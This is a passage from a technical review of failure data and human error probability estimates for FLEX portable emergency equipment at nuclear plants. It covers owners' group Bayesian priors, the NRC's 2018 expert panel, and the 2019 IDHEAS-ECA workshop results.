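|---|---|---|---|---|
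| Medium-voltage diesel generator | 67 / 2,346 | 0.029 | 0.0029 | 10 |
| Medium-pressure diesel centrifugal pump | 24 / 1,659 | 0.014 | 0.0022 | 7 |
| Low-pressure diesel centrifugal pump | 40 / 1,666 | 0.024 | 0.0022 | 11 |

An analyst who had used the rates for installed equipment on portable equipment would therefore have been wrong by about a factor of ten, even under test conditions.

The dispute was mainly about equipment with little data. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior distribution, which represents what is known beforehand, and updates it with the observed failures. For equipment groups with fewer than 50 starts or 100 running hours, the owners' group used what it called a weakly informed prior, which was the distribution for installed equipment with its mean multiplied by 4 and its spread increased.

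Gentillon and colleagues found no verifiable justification for the value of 4. The ratios in the table suggest that it was too low, at least for failures to start. They also found that the owners' group had adjusted the width of the prior after looking at the updated result, so the prior was no longer independent of the data. The analysis contained a calculation error, and some equipment groups were very small, including one with only two pumps, both at the same site. Gentillon and colleagues judged the resulting distributions deficient for use in risk assessments.

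The group of low-pressure, motor-driven positive displacement pumps had run for 27 hours in total without failing. The weakly informed prior gave an updated failure rate of 0.00048 an hour, almost exactly four times the installed rate. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, assumes very little and gives (failures + 0.5) / hours, which is 0.5 / 27, or about 0.019 an hour. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40 because, with only 27 hours of data, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

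The NRC extended its audit to examine these unique statistical techniques and closed it in May 2020. It concluded that the data would provide a robust basis for equipment failure probabilities if the owners' group addressed the concerns. The owners' group then combined the small equipment groups, for example by treating all portable diesel generators as one type, and made the Jeffreys prior its default.

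In the revised results, a portable diesel generator fails to start with a probability of 0.0435, about 15 times the rate for installed generators. Linthicum and Powell also give 0.2472 for failing to run for 24 hours. This appears to be an hourly rate of 0.0103 multiplied by 24. At a constant rate, the probability of at least one failure in that time is 1 − e^(−0.2472), or about 0.22.

The reported failure rates for running portable pumps and generators are higher than expected. Plants rarely run the equipment for more than an hour, so a few failures in a small number of hours produce a high rate, and applying that rate to a full day is a considerable extrapolation. Some early failures may also reflect initial problems that plants have since corrected. The failures to start, however, come from thousands of attempts and are harder to attribute to chance.

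These results contradict the original assumption in NEI's white paper that the equipment would have a failure probability of 0.01 if the plant kept a spare. NEI called this value conservative, but the NRC's licensing staff had objected that it needed support from test data and seemed to ignore common-cause failures. The owners' group's later figures give a probability of about 0.25 that a generator fails to start or to run for a day. If two generators each have to run for the full day and fail independently, the probability that both fail is about 0.06. It would be lower if a crew could repair one of them, and higher if a shared fault such as bad fuel could disable both.

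New data also take time to reach PRA models. In 2021, Park and colleagues still used a failure-to-start rate of 0.00286 for a FLEX generator, close to the rate for installed generators.

### Why the people have no such data set

Counting equipment failures was possible because plants start their generators regularly for maintenance, and a generator that does not start has clearly failed. Staff also record faults so they can be repaired. A full deployment happens much less often and needs several people, and a crew that finishes slowly after correcting two mistakes could count as a success or a failure depending on the time available. At twenty scored drills a year, it would take about 117 years to collect as many attempts as the 2,346 generator starts.

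The equipment records may hide human errors. Analysts for the owners' group did not count a failure if a second or third attempt soon started the machine without much troubleshooting. That is sensible for measuring the machine's reliability, but the results would not include the error of a worker who set a switch wrongly, noticed and tried again.

Plants could collect error data for some steps at little cost. If staff recorded mistakes during routine starts of portable generators, analysts could calculate an error rate for ordinary conditions. The Korean calculation uses 0.0042 for forgetting to start the generator. At a similar rate, 2,346 starts would produce about ten mistakes, enough for a rough estimate. Analysts would still have to decide how much a flood increases the rate, but they would no longer have to take the starting value from a 1983 handbook.

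## The NRC's 2018 expert estimates for FLEX

In 2015 NRC staff criticised the industry's HEP of 0.1 because no analysis or data supported it, but in 2018 the NRC still had no better numbers of its own. It obtained some by expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which specialists estimate probabilities. Xing and colleagues finished this work in 2018 and published it in 2020. They asked six people who knew FLEX or plant operations how often crews would fail at the main tasks in two scenarios. One is the flood in which a crew has to connect a portable generator in the dark.

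### Why the NRC asked experts

Xing and colleagues accepted that data are better than judgement where they can be collected, and they considered gathering results from FLEX training. But training was infrequent and there was no system for recording errors, so collecting enough data would have taken years. A panel was quicker and cheaper, and by 2018 some operators, trainers and NRC auditors had seen plants prepare and test the strategies. In *Use of “data” to inform expert judgment of HEPs of Ex-CR actions*, Xing (2018) reported that the team knew of no systematic effort to collect numerical data on actions outside the control room, and called for one.

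The panel's answers strengthened the case for collecting data. The experts estimated failure probabilities between 0.05 and 0.16 for most of the work with portable equipment. If crews fail that often, about five years of scored drills could test the panel's estimates for fine weather. The NRC had good reason to want numbers sooner, but it did not have to rely on judgement indefinitely.

The project team gave the experts error rates from related work, including data from German nuclear plants. Workers there made one error in 490 attempts at operating circuit breakers and one in 33 at connecting a certain type of cable. For maintenance tasks more generally, Xing cites one error in 888 attempts at frequent tasks, four in 173 at rare tasks under normal conditions, and three in 22 at rare tasks when other conditions were also unfavourable. The last rate is about 0.14, close to many of the panel's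 estimates for the flood, but with only 22 attempts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.35.

The team also reviewed more than 300 official reports of errors by plant staff outside the control room. The reports describe what can go wrong, such as a wiring mistake that disabled a diesel generator, but they give no error rates because nobody counted the successful attempts.

### The panel and its two scenarios

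Three of the experts worked for the NRC and three came from industry. One had been on site for 50 of the NRC's audits of the new strategies. Another had looked after the EOPs at Three Mile Island since 2006, and a third had spent five years helping recover that site's damaged reactor. But nobody had used FLEX in a real emergency, so the experts still had to extrapolate.

The six experts met in five teleconferences and one face-to-face workshop. They made initial estimates before the workshop, presented them in turn and took questions from the others, and could revise them afterwards. The organisers wanted the range of informed opinion, so they did not push for agreement, and they gave all six experts equal weight.

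In the scenario without an external hazard, the plant loses its connection to the grid on a sunny day while one of its two emergency diesel generators is disassembled for maintenance. The crew may bring out the portable generator as a precaution. Later the second diesel fails, and the crew has to decide whether to declare an ELAP. In the other scenario, the flood disables both diesels at the start.

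The experts estimated HEPs for five actions in each scenario: using a portable generator, using a portable pump, refilling a water tank from another source, declaring an ELAP, and deep load shedding. Deep load shedding means switching off all but the most important equipment so that the batteries last until the generator is running.

The experts also discussed clearing debris after the flood and restoring equipment if the grid came back after load shedding. They were so unsure about both that they recommended treating every HEP between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

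Xing and colleagues told the experts to assume that crews always had enough time, because they wanted the estimates as benchmarks for a new NRC method that calculates the chance of running out of time separately. They also set fatigue to normal because it was hard to assess, although they expected crews in a real accident to be very tired. The estimates therefore leave out lack of time and fatigue, both of which the crews at Fukushima Daiichi faced.

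### What the experts estimated

For each task, the experts each gave a 1st percentile (the best case), a 50th percentile (the central estimate) and a 99th percentile (the worst case). The table shows the published averages of the six experts' answers in that order.

| Task | No external hazard | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to use generator | 0.016, 0.052, 0.10 | Part of declaring ELAP |
| Transport generator | 0.023, 0.057, 0.27 | 0.038, 0.14, 0.52 |
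| Connect and start generator | 0.027, 0.088, 0.31 | 0.043, 0.16, 0.41 |
| Operate generator | 0.024, 0.052, 0.22 | 0.036, 0.12, 0.44 |
| Decide to use pump | 0.034, 0.055, 0.10 | Part of declaring ELAP |
| Transport pump | 0.016, 0.058, 0.33 | 0.023, 0.12, 0.47 |
| Connect pump | 0.019, 0.078, 0.27 | 0.036, 0.13, 0.45 |
| Start and operate pump | 0.017, 0.050, 0.21 | 0.043, 0.14, 0.44 |
| Decide to refill tank | 0.034, 0.057, 0.11 | 0.030, 0.060, 0.091 |
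| Refill tank | 0.010, 0.046, 0.28 | 0.072, 0.14, 0.36 |
| Declare ELAP | 0.046, 0.31, 0.66 | 0.089, 0.19, 0.35 |
| Deep load shedding | 0.011, 0.063, 0.22 | 0.025, 0.080, 0.31 |

By these estimates, the chance of failing at least one of the three tasks in the flood (transporting, connecting and operating the generator) is about 0.36 if the tasks are independent. That is higher than the Korean step-by-step estimate of about 0.006, which left out transport, and the Canadian method's starting value of 0.1.

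The experts disagreed about how hard it is to connect a generator. One gave the task an error probability of 0.01 in both scenarios because the connectors are colour-coded and the job seemed much like ordinary emergency work. Another expected the crew to have to open many circuit breakers first, using a procedure that nobody had physically tested. Missing one breaker could trip the generator. For the flood, that expert pictured people joining several cables in wind and rain while propping doors open, and gave an error probability of 0.3.

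Some of this disagreement came from different assumptions about where the work would take place. The flood scenario placed the equipment outdoors unless the instructions specified otherwise, but two experts assumed the generator or its connection points were indoors. They gave 0.01 and 0.06, while the other four experts' estimates averaged 0.24. The published average of 0.16 does not describe either situation well.

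The experts worried that a crew using a pump might not know whether the water was reaching the reactor. The hoses are large, the flow is relatively small, and an open valve could send the water elsewhere. Someone also has to keep cleaning the strainers if the water comes from a river or the sea. One expert recalled a test in which staff took hours to get a pump running.

The panel gave deep load shedding a fairly low HEP because operators routinely open breakers. In the panel's scenario, one person has to open 18 breakers in two places, without special labels or a second person to check. Missing one breaker counts as failure, although one expert objected that opening 17 would still save most of the battery power.

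This is the easiest estimate to compare with data. At the German rate of one error in 490, a person opening 18 breakers would make at least one error about 3.6% of the time, if the errors are independent. The panel's estimates of 6.3% for fine weather and 8% for the flood are plausible by comparison, but the experts had the German figure when they made them, so they are not an independent check.

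Some plants would have to open more than 70 breakers. At the error rate implied by the panel's 6.3%, the HEP for 70 breakers would be about 0.22. The experts disagreed about whether a longer list would matter. If the largest loads come first in the procedure, missing a small load near the end may do little harm. They were more confident about labels and thought special reflective ones could cut the HEP by a factor of two to ten.

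### Why declaring an ELAP scored so high

The crew should declare an ELAP if AC power has been out for an hour and they do not expect it back within four hours of losing it. The experts thought a crew would easily notice that the power was out, but might take too long to give up on restoring it.

Declaring an ELAP has drawbacks. The load shedding that follows may cut the power needed to restart a diesel generator and ruin equipment such as oil pumps. The crew must also shift its attention from permanent equipment it knows well to portable equipment it has barely used. If crew members think a repair is close, they may be tempted to wait a little longer. One expert expected the person in charge to use the whole hour in the hope of better news.

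Crews meet the time limit in simulator training, but the experts doubted that they would meet it in a real event. They cited a fire at one plant where crews knew they should abandon the control room but said they would leave only if they physically could not stay. They also compared the ELAP decision with "feed and bleed", an older emergency cooling technique. Operators had probably hesitated to use it at first too, but after many years they had clear criteria and confidence in it. Reluctance to declare an ELAP may therefore fade as crews gain experience.

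Poor information adds to the difficulty. The crew may not know whether a diesel needs a small repair or has a broken crankshaft. Xing's compilation includes a study of airline pilots deciding what to do about ice. The pilots made errors 8% of the time with accurate and adequate information, 21% with accurate but inadequate information and 73% with misleading information. Cockpits differ from control rooms, but these error rates make an HEP of 0.2 or 0.3 for a poorly informed decision seem less extreme.

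The published average HEP for declaring an ELAP is lower in a flood, at 0.19 instead of 0.31. Some experts reasoned that a manager who can see the damage will more easily accept that the power is not coming back.

However, the 0.19 appears to be a mistake. The six central estimates that Xing and colleagues list for the flood are 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.29. One expert's three values are listed as 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0. If they had been 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, all three published averages would be correct. The expert may have revised the estimate after the team calculated the averages. A few other published averages also differ from the averages of the listed estimates, but this is the largest discrepancy among the central values.

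The estimates for the two scenarios are almost the same, at 0.29 for the flood and 0.31 for fine weather, because the experts disagreed about the flood's effect. Four thought it would make the decision easier, and two thought it would make it harder. One of those two expected people to be overwhelmed by assessing damage, evacuating staff and sorting through unreliable reports. The panel gave the example of a message that people are "getting there in an hour", which a listener might take to mean that the job will be finished by then.

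The estimates also count a declaration after 70 minutes as a failure. That may be stricter than necessary for a PRA, because the batteries might still last long enough. Waiting would have been the right decision if a diesel generator had started in the 65th minute.

### Averaging the answers

The experts' central estimates for the same action can differ by a factor of ten, according to Xing and colleagues, but individual answers sometimes differ by much more. For deciding to refill the water tank in fine weather, one expert gave 0.001 and another gave 0.25, which is 250 times higher. The expert who gave 0.001 started from SPAR-H's nominal HEP for diagnosis and reduced it because the crew had plenty of time. The expert who gave 0.25 pointed out that somebody would have to decide to use this source outside the kind of emergency for which FLEX was designed.

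When answers differ this much, the method of averaging matters. A single high answer has a large effect on the arithmetic mean, while a single low answer can sharply reduce the geometric mean, which is the sixth root of the product of the six values. For deciding to use the generator in fine weather, the arithmetic mean is 0.052 and the geometric mean is 0.023. One expert's answer of 0.17 accounts for more than half of the arithmetic mean.

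Xing and colleagues calculated both arithmetic and geometric means but reported the arithmetic means as their results. They cite research showing that geometric averaging works best when experts are independent and well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Xing and colleagues did not think their experts were well calibrated, since there were no direct data for calibration. That is a sensible reason for their choice. Their other reason, that most estimates varied by less than a factor of ten, does not hold for several of the tasks.

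The bounds are harder to defend than the central values. For declaring an ELAP in the flood, one expert gave a range of 0.001 to 0.1 and another gave 0.3 to 0.9. These ranges do not overlap, yet each expert was nearly certain that the HEP lay within their own. Averaging the ends of the ranges hides this conflict and makes the panel seem more certain than it was.

The published 99th percentile for that task is 0.35, which implies a 1% chance that the HEP is higher. But two of the six experts had central estimates of 0.5 and 0.8, so each gave at least an even chance that the HEP was 0.5 or more. Weighting all six experts equally gives at least a one-in-six chance of an HEP that high.

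To combine the opinions properly, the team needed each expert's full probability distribution, which would show how likely the expert considered each value between the best and worst cases. The experts said they did not know enough about FLEX to provide one. Xing and colleagues call the lack of distributions, and of any systematic way to combine the experts' uncertainty, a "fundamental flaw" in the elicitation and its results.

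It also affects the central values. A PRA normally uses the mean of the distribution for an HEP, but the experts gave medians. They said they would have given the same number for the mean, but the two probably differ when the range is lopsided. For example, one expert gave 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 for transporting the generator in fine weather. If that expert's uncertainty followed a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the mean would be about 0.08 instead of 0.05.

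### Combining the actions

The strategy fails if the crew fails at any one of four actions: declaring the ELAP, shedding loads, using the generator or using the pump. In the flood, these comprise eight tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of completing them all is the product of the eight chances of success:

(0.86 × 0.84 × 0.88) × (0.88 × 0.87 × 0.86) × 0.81 × 0.92 ≈ 0.31

The first bracket covers the generator and the second covers the pump. The last two numbers are for declaring the ELAP and shedding loads. The chance that the strategy fails is therefore about 0.69. With 0.29 for declaring the ELAP, it rises to about 0.73.

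For the scenario without a hazard, the same calculation gives about 0.61. It uses ten tasks, because deciding to use the generator and deciding to use the pump have their own HEPs. The result is probably too low, because the experts estimated the equipment tasks on the assumption that one diesel was still running. They thought losing that diesel would raise the HEPs by a factor of two to five. Doubling the eight equipment HEPs raises the result to about 0.77.

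Neither result includes clearing debris, which the crew may have to do before they can move the equipment in a flood. If every HEP from 0 to 1 is equally likely for clearing debris, the average HEP is 0.5. Adding this as another independent task would raise the chance of failure in the flood from 0.69 to about 0.84.

These calculations assume no dependence, but the same people would carry out many of the tasks, with the same training and in the same weather. Complete dependence is the opposite extreme, where any crew that manages the hardest task also manages all the others, so the chance that the strategy fails equals the largest single HEP. Using the published values, this is 0.19 in the flood and 0.31 in fine weather.

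A shared cause can produce a result between full independence and full dependence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 80% of floods are mild, with an HEP of 0.05 for each task, and 20% are severe, with an HEP of 0.5. The average HEP is 0.14, close to the panel's estimates for handling the equipment. Treating six such tasks as independent gives a 60% chance of at least one failure. The chance is actually 26% in a mild flood and 98% in a severe one, or 41% overall. It is lower than 60% because failures are concentrated in the severe floods, where several are likely to happen together.

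Dependence lowers the chance of failure here because the crew must succeed at every task. It raises the chance of failure when one task is a backup for another and only one needs to succeed. Treating two such tasks as independent gives a 2% chance that both fail, but the same mixture of floods gives about 5%. Ignoring dependence can therefore make an estimate either too cautious or too optimistic.

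### The panel's estimate for the whole strategy

Xing and colleagues also asked the experts directly how likely the whole strategy was to fail in a real event. The experts' answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 and averaged 0.51. The team compared this average with a combined HEP of 0.55 for the four actions and treated the agreement as a "sanity check".

They do not explain how they reached 0.55. Multiplying the chances of success gives a higher result in either scenario. Adding 0.14 for the generator, 0.14 for the pump, 0.19 for declaring the ELAP and 0.08 for load shedding gives 0.55, but this may be a coincidence. That sum includes only one of the three tasks for each piece of equipment.

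Even if the 0.55 is sound, the agreement is weak evidence because the same six experts supplied both numbers. If they were all too pessimistic about FLEX, both numbers would be too high and could still agree, so the comparison can only show whether the experts were consistent. The test is also easy to pass, because any value from 0.19 to 0.69 is compatible with the published flood estimates under some level of dependence between none and complete.

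The experts seem to have been less consistent individually than their averages imply. If the eight flood tasks are treated as independent, each expert's central estimates combine to give an overall failure probability between 0.41 and 0.89, with an average of 0.72. Four of the six results are above 0.7, but no expert's direct estimate for the whole strategy was above 0.6. The experts may have allowed for dependence between tasks when they made the direct estimates, or they may have underestimated how quickly moderate chances of failure add up.

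Dependence cannot explain every case. One expert is listed as giving a probability of 0.8 for failing to declare an ELAP in the flood. The strategy cannot succeed more often than its first step, so that expert's overall failure estimate should have been at least 0.8. Perhaps the expert was thinking of the other scenario, or changed the ELAP estimate later.

The team also compared the panel's estimates with HEPs from different people. Two existing PRA models gave HEPs of 0.1 and 0.12 for ordinary load shedding, close to the panel's 0.063 and 0.08 for deep load shedding. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the models' values were presumably analysts' estimates too.

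A better test of the overall figure would be to give the same scenarios to a second panel that had not seen the first panel's answers, or to count failures in full drills.

The experts saw FLEX as worthwhile despite its high chance of failure, because it was an extra layer of defence that crews would use in an emergency whatever the odds. They said that it did not necessarily reduce risk. But by their own estimate the strategy works about half the time, so if the core would otherwise melt, it would roughly halve the risk from that type of accident. Equipment failures and late completion would reduce the benefit, but giving FLEX no credit would still be more pessimistic than the panel's estimate.

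### Shortcuts in the process and the effect of training

Xing and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They skipped a planned pilot because they could not recruit suitable people in time. A two-hour teleconference replaced the workshop at which the experts were supposed to review the error data together, so some experts used the data more than others. The facilitators did not require the experts to say which data they had used. The panel was still filling in details of the scenarios during the workshop that did take place, which may help explain why people made different assumptions about shelter. Two reviewers followed the project throughout but never wrote a final assessment.

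The team thought a separate meeting to settle the scenarios would have helped. That seems right, and such a meeting would probably have improved the estimates more than a better averaging formula. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024, includes training and piloting in its recommended process and lists advice on how to weight experts' answers as future work.

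The panel's most practical suggestion was to add FLEX to the formal programme that US plants use to decide what staff need to learn and how often they should practise. FLEX was not part of that programme in 2018. Some experts thought plants should get no credit for FLEX until it was included, while others said that including it would reduce their own HEP estimates about tenfold.

If every HEP in the flood scenario fell by a factor of ten, the chance that the strategy fails would drop from 0.69 to about 0.10, assuming independence. Training probably would not improve every task that much. Practice should help a crew connect cables or decide sooner to declare an ELAP, but it would help less with deep water or a blocked road. In SPAR-H, improving training from low to nominal cuts the HEP for diagnosis tenfold, but the HEP for action only threefold.

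The experts had also been reluctant to estimate how much each performance-influencing factor contributes to the HEPs, which *Use of Expert Judgment to Support Human Reliability Analysis* (Kichline, Xing and colleagues, 2018) describes as one of the study's aims. Only two experts offered numbers, and those were limited. The panel objected that a single factor rarely changes on its own in real operations, and that research should determine the size of its effect instead of expert judgement.

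## IDHEAS-ECA and the FLEX workshop of 2019

The NRC was already developing IDHEAS-ECA, a method that bases the effects of conditions such as darkness on collected data, as the 2018 panel wanted. In December 2019, a group of analysts tried a draft of it on FLEX actions. Their HEPs for shedding loads and for moving and connecting a generator averaged about 25 to 100 times lower than the panel's estimates for the flood.

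The work began with a request from the NRC's commissioners for a single HRA method, or at least for guidance on which method to use when. NRC staff tested existing methods in simulator benchmarks, then set out to combine their strengths in a new one. The NRC published the full description in 2022 as *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. It intends the method for both ordinary control-room work and situations that older methods did not cover, including the use of FLEX equipment.

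### How the method builds an HEP

The analyst first describes the accident and defines the action, including the cue that starts it and the result that counts as success. They then divide the action into critical tasks, all of which the crew must complete. The NRC advises using as few tasks as possible and splitting an action only where conditions differ between its parts.

A critical task can fail if any of the cognitive functions it requires fails. The table shows the five functions and the lowest HEP for each in the 2019 draft. The lowest HEP applies when no condition makes the task harder.

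| Function | What people have to do | Lowest HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice cues and gather information | 0.0001 |
| Understanding | Make sense of the information | 0.001 |
| Decisionmaking | Choose or plan a response | 0.001 |
| Action execution | Carry out the response | 0.0001 |
| Interteam coordination | Work with other teams | 0.001 |

Each failure is defined as occurring after the earlier functions succeeded. A failure of understanding, for example, means that the crew noticed the right cues but drew the wrong conclusion. If the analyst decides a task does not require a function, that function adds nothing to the HEP.

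IDHEAS-ECA has 20 performance-influencing factors. Three of them set a base HEP for each function: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Each contributes a probability from a table, and the analyst combines them:

Base HEP = 1 − (1 − P_familiarity) × (1 − P_information) × (1 − P_complexity)

The other 17 factors, such as visibility, staffing and time pressure, have weights. A weight is the error rate under the adverse condition divided by the error rate without it, so a weight of 2 means that people make twice as many errors. The HEP for the function is then:

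HEP = base HEP × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

R, the recovery factor, stays at 1 unless the analyst can show that somebody would notice the mistake and have time to correct it. The NRC gives no standard values for R and warns against counting the same check twice, because the underlying data already come from people who checked their own or each other's work. The Korean calculation for a portable generator, by contrast, used recovery factors to lower its HEP more than thirtyfold.

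SPAR-H multiplies the effects of adverse conditions, whereas IDHEAS-ECA adds them. If three conditions each make errors five times as likely and the base HEP is 0.01, IDHEAS-ECA gives 0.01 × (1 + 4 + 4 + 4), or 0.13, while SPAR-H gives 0.56. Adding is reasonable if each condition causes its own separate errors, but it will underestimate the HEP if conditions reinforce each other. For example, cold hands may matter little to a worker who can see a connector but a great deal to one who has to find it by touch.

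The analyst combines the functions, and then the critical tasks, by multiplying their chances of success. The result is P_c, the probability that the crew fails through error although there is enough time. The last step adds P_t, the probability that the time required exceeds the time available:

HEP for the action = 1 − (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_t)

If P_c is 0.006 and P_t is 0.05, the HEP is about 0.056. Time pressure belongs in P_c, because people who hurry make more mistakes even if they finish in time. P_t is calculated on the assumption that they work at a normal pace.

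### Connecting a generator after an earthquake

*Applying HRA to FLEX – Using IDHEAS-ECA* (2020), by Cooper and Franklin of the NRC, is the companion volume to the report on the 2018 panel and lists the factors each analyst chose at the workshop. In one scenario, an earthquake leaves a boiling water reactor without AC power, and the crew has to deploy the FLEX generator. The analysts assumed the route was already clear and the crew would use the planned parking place. They split the action into two critical tasks, transporting the generator and then connecting and starting it.

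One analyst, Subject C, decided that transport required only action execution. The analyst identified one adverse condition, that crews rarely perform this kind of work, and rated it 1 on a scale from 1 (mildest) to 10. This gives an HEP of 0.001.

For connecting and starting the generator, Subject C again selected only action execution and chose three conditions:

- crews rarely perform the work, again at level 1 (0.001)
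- the procedure is straightforward but has many steps (0.001)
- the crew feels time pressure (a weight of 3)

The first two give a base HEP of 1 − 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.002. Time pressure raises it to 0.002 × (1 + 2), or 0.006. Other analysts' results confirm these values. One analyst who selected only the long procedure for this task got 0.001, and another who added time pressure to the transport task got 0.003 instead of 0.001.

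Together the two tasks have an HEP of 1 − 0.999 × 0.994, or about 0.007 (roughly one failure in 140 attempts). This figure excludes P_t, the chance of running out of time. The analysts discussed P_t at the workshop but did not use it consistently, partly because the scenarios left some of the times undefined.

Darkness would change this result only slightly. *Comments on RIL-2020-02* (Stetkar, 2020), a risk consultant's review of the method's February 2020 version, gives poor lighting a weight of 2 for action execution. Adding poor lighting to Subject C's ratings raises the HEP for connecting and starting the generator from 0.006 to 0.008.

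### Where the weights come from

In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra collected the evidence through a large literature review. They drew on nuclear operating records and simulators, operating records from other industries, laboratory experiments, and expert judgement about nuclear HEPs. They sorted the data into 27 tables. Twenty cover the individual factors, with separate tables for visibility, temperature, resistance to movement, portable tools and physical demands, all of which matter for FLEX. Others cover the lowest error rates people achieve, the combined effect of several factors, and recovery from errors.

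Ratios let the NRC use studies unrelated to reactors. In an invented example, if warehouse workers misread 2% of labels in good light and 4% in poor light, the weight for poor light is 2. This method avoids the need for error counts from FLEX, which don't exist, but it assumes that the ratio stays the same when the work changes. Working by torchlight may not raise the error rate for joining heavy cables by the same factor as for reading labels.

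According to Cooper and Franklin, IDHEAS is the first NRC method since THERP with its own database. Agreement between IDHEAS-ECA and an older method would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement between two methods that both borrow from THERP. IDHEAS-ECA is less independent of the 2018 panel, because the NRC commissioned the panel's estimates partly to inform the new method.

### The plant visits and the three scenarios

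Before the workshop, many of the analysts visited a boiling water reactor and a pressurised water reactor with specialists who had put FLEX into practice. At the first plant, they watched a simulator crew respond to an earthquake and the loss of all AC power. The crew moved easily from its EOPs to the FLEX guidelines. Operators there train to do this after an hour without AC power, and the move counts as declaring an ELAP, so no separate announcement is needed. The few breakers for load shedding had blue tags. Plants across the industry use common electrical connectors.

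Six analysts, three from the NRC and three from industry, took part in the workshop at NRC headquarters, and five produced complete results. All worked from the same written descriptions of three scenarios.

The earthquake scenario required the crew to declare an ELAP, shed loads, deploy the generator and vent the containment. The analysts also considered two variations on the ELAP decision. In the first, the batteries last longer and the procedure requires the crew to declare an ELAP within an hour if they cannot restore power within four hours. In the second, it is also less obvious that power will stay off.

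The other two scenarios take place at pressurised water reactors on an ordinary day. In one, the plant loses its normal feedwater, and its only working auxiliary pump fails an hour later. The shift manager has to decide to send for a FLEX pump, which takes another hour to deploy. Cooper and Franklin acknowledge that they designed the scenario to leave enough time, since crews in a typical PRA scenario of this kind have about 45 minutes.

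In the last scenario, one emergency diesel generator is out of service for long repairs. As a precaution, the plant has connected three large portable generators, with only the breakers left to close. An extra operator is in the control room day and night with a written plan for using them. When the grid and the other diesel fail, this operator sends a colleague to start the portable generators, and power returns about 40 minutes after the reactor trips.

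### How far the analysts agreed

The table shows the HEPs, rounded, and how many times higher the highest is than the lowest.

| Action | A | B | C | D | E | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare ELAP | 0.0011 | 0.14 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 | 128 |
| Declare ELAP, ambiguous procedure | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.0021 | 27 |
| Declare ELAP, prospects also unclear | None given | 0.08 | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 6 |
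| Shed loads | 0.006 | 0.0022 | 0.0031 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 3 |
| Transport generator | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 |
| Connect and start generator | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 12 |
| Vent containment | None given | 0.0021 | 0.027 | 0.027 | None given | 13 |
| Decide to use FLEX pump, no hazard | 0.0033 | 0.016 | 0.0042 | 0.013 | 0.0017 | 9 |
| Start pre-connected generators, no hazard | 0.0031 | 0.025 | 0.0041 | 0.0047 | 0.0011 | 23 |

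Cooper and Franklin conclude that the HEPs were generally consistent to within a factor of ten, with a few outliers. When every analyst is included, the HEPs are that consistent in only four of the nine rows. Leaving out the most distant value in each row raises the count to eight, but there is no independent reason to think that the outliers are wrong and the other values right.

The analysts disagreed most about whether the crew would declare an ELAP on time. Subject C reasoned that the one-hour limit was "set in stone" and selected no adverse conditions. Subject B thought operators would keep trying to restore power and would not want to undo the load shedding if power was about to return. Several experts on the 2018 panel had the same worry. Subject B therefore selected "competing or conflicting goals", which alone set the HEP at 0.14. Both analysts had read that the rule was clear, but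 they disagreed about whether the crew would follow it, a judgement that IDHEAS-ECA leaves to the analyst.

Subject B's HEPs also moved in the wrong direction. They fell from 0.14 to 0.03 when the procedure became ambiguous, apparently because the analyst replaced conflicting goals with unreliable information instead of selecting both. Subject E's HEP fell slightly as well. Cooper and Franklin write that every analyst except Subject C produced a higher HEP for this variation, but their tables show an increase for only two of the five.

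Four analysts gave transporting the generator an HEP of 0.001, but for different reasons. Three thought the crew might make a mistake because it rarely did the work, while the fourth selected only a failure of coordination between teams. With so few values to choose from, analysts can easily arrive at the same HEP without agreeing about what might go wrong.

For venting, Subjects C and D chose the same conditions, including a poorly designed procedure, an unfamiliar task and several teams to coordinate. Subject D noted that the operators would have to clear people from part of the reactor building and work with chemistry staff to estimate the release. Subject B considered the procedure clear and the pressure easy to monitor, and gave an HEP thirteen times lower.

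The workshop tested only part of an analyst's job, because everyone received the same description of each scenario. Earlier benchmark studies had found that analysts often disagree because they understand a situation differently, so the results would probably have varied more if analysts had written their own descriptions. The discussions may also have brought the results closer together, although the organisers encouraged people to record their original choices.

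### Why the HEPs are so much lower than the panel's

The table compares the averages for the earthquake with the 2018 panel's average central estimates.

| Task | 2018 panel, flood | 2018 panel, no external hazard | 2019 analysts, earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare ELAP | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.029 |
| Shed loads | 0.08 | 0.063 | 0.0031 |
| Transport generator | 0.14 | 0.057 | 0.0014 |
| Connect and start generator | 0.16 | 0.088 | 0.0054 |

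Subject B's 0.14 accounts for nearly all of the 2019 average for declaring an ELAP. The other four analysts averaged 0.0015.

If the four tasks are independent, the panel's flood estimates give a 46% chance of failing at least one. The 2019 analysts' individual results range from 0.5% to 15%, and four of the five are 2% or less.

Cooper and Franklin attribute the lower HEPs partly to better information, arguing that analysts who lack detail tend to be cautious. But the plant visits also showed that the plants were better prepared than the one the panel had imagined. The panel's load shedding involved 18 breakers in two places with no special labels, whereas the 2019 analysts considered a few tagged breakers in one area. The 2019 task was easier and should have a lower HEP, so the difference does not show that the panel was wrong about the harder task. Cooper and Franklin advise analysts to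 confirm that their own plant resembles the two in the study before using the results.

The weather explains little of the difference, because even without an external hazard, the panel's estimates are about 10 to 40 times higher than the 2019 averages for an earthquake.

Plants had also begun to develop FLEX training through the formal programme that the panel recommended, and the FLEX guidelines were now part of the EOPs. Some of the panel's experts had said that formal training would cut their estimates tenfold. That would more than account for the difference between the estimates for declaring an ELAP, but the panel's flood estimates for the other three tasks would still be about three to ten times higher than the analysts' averages.

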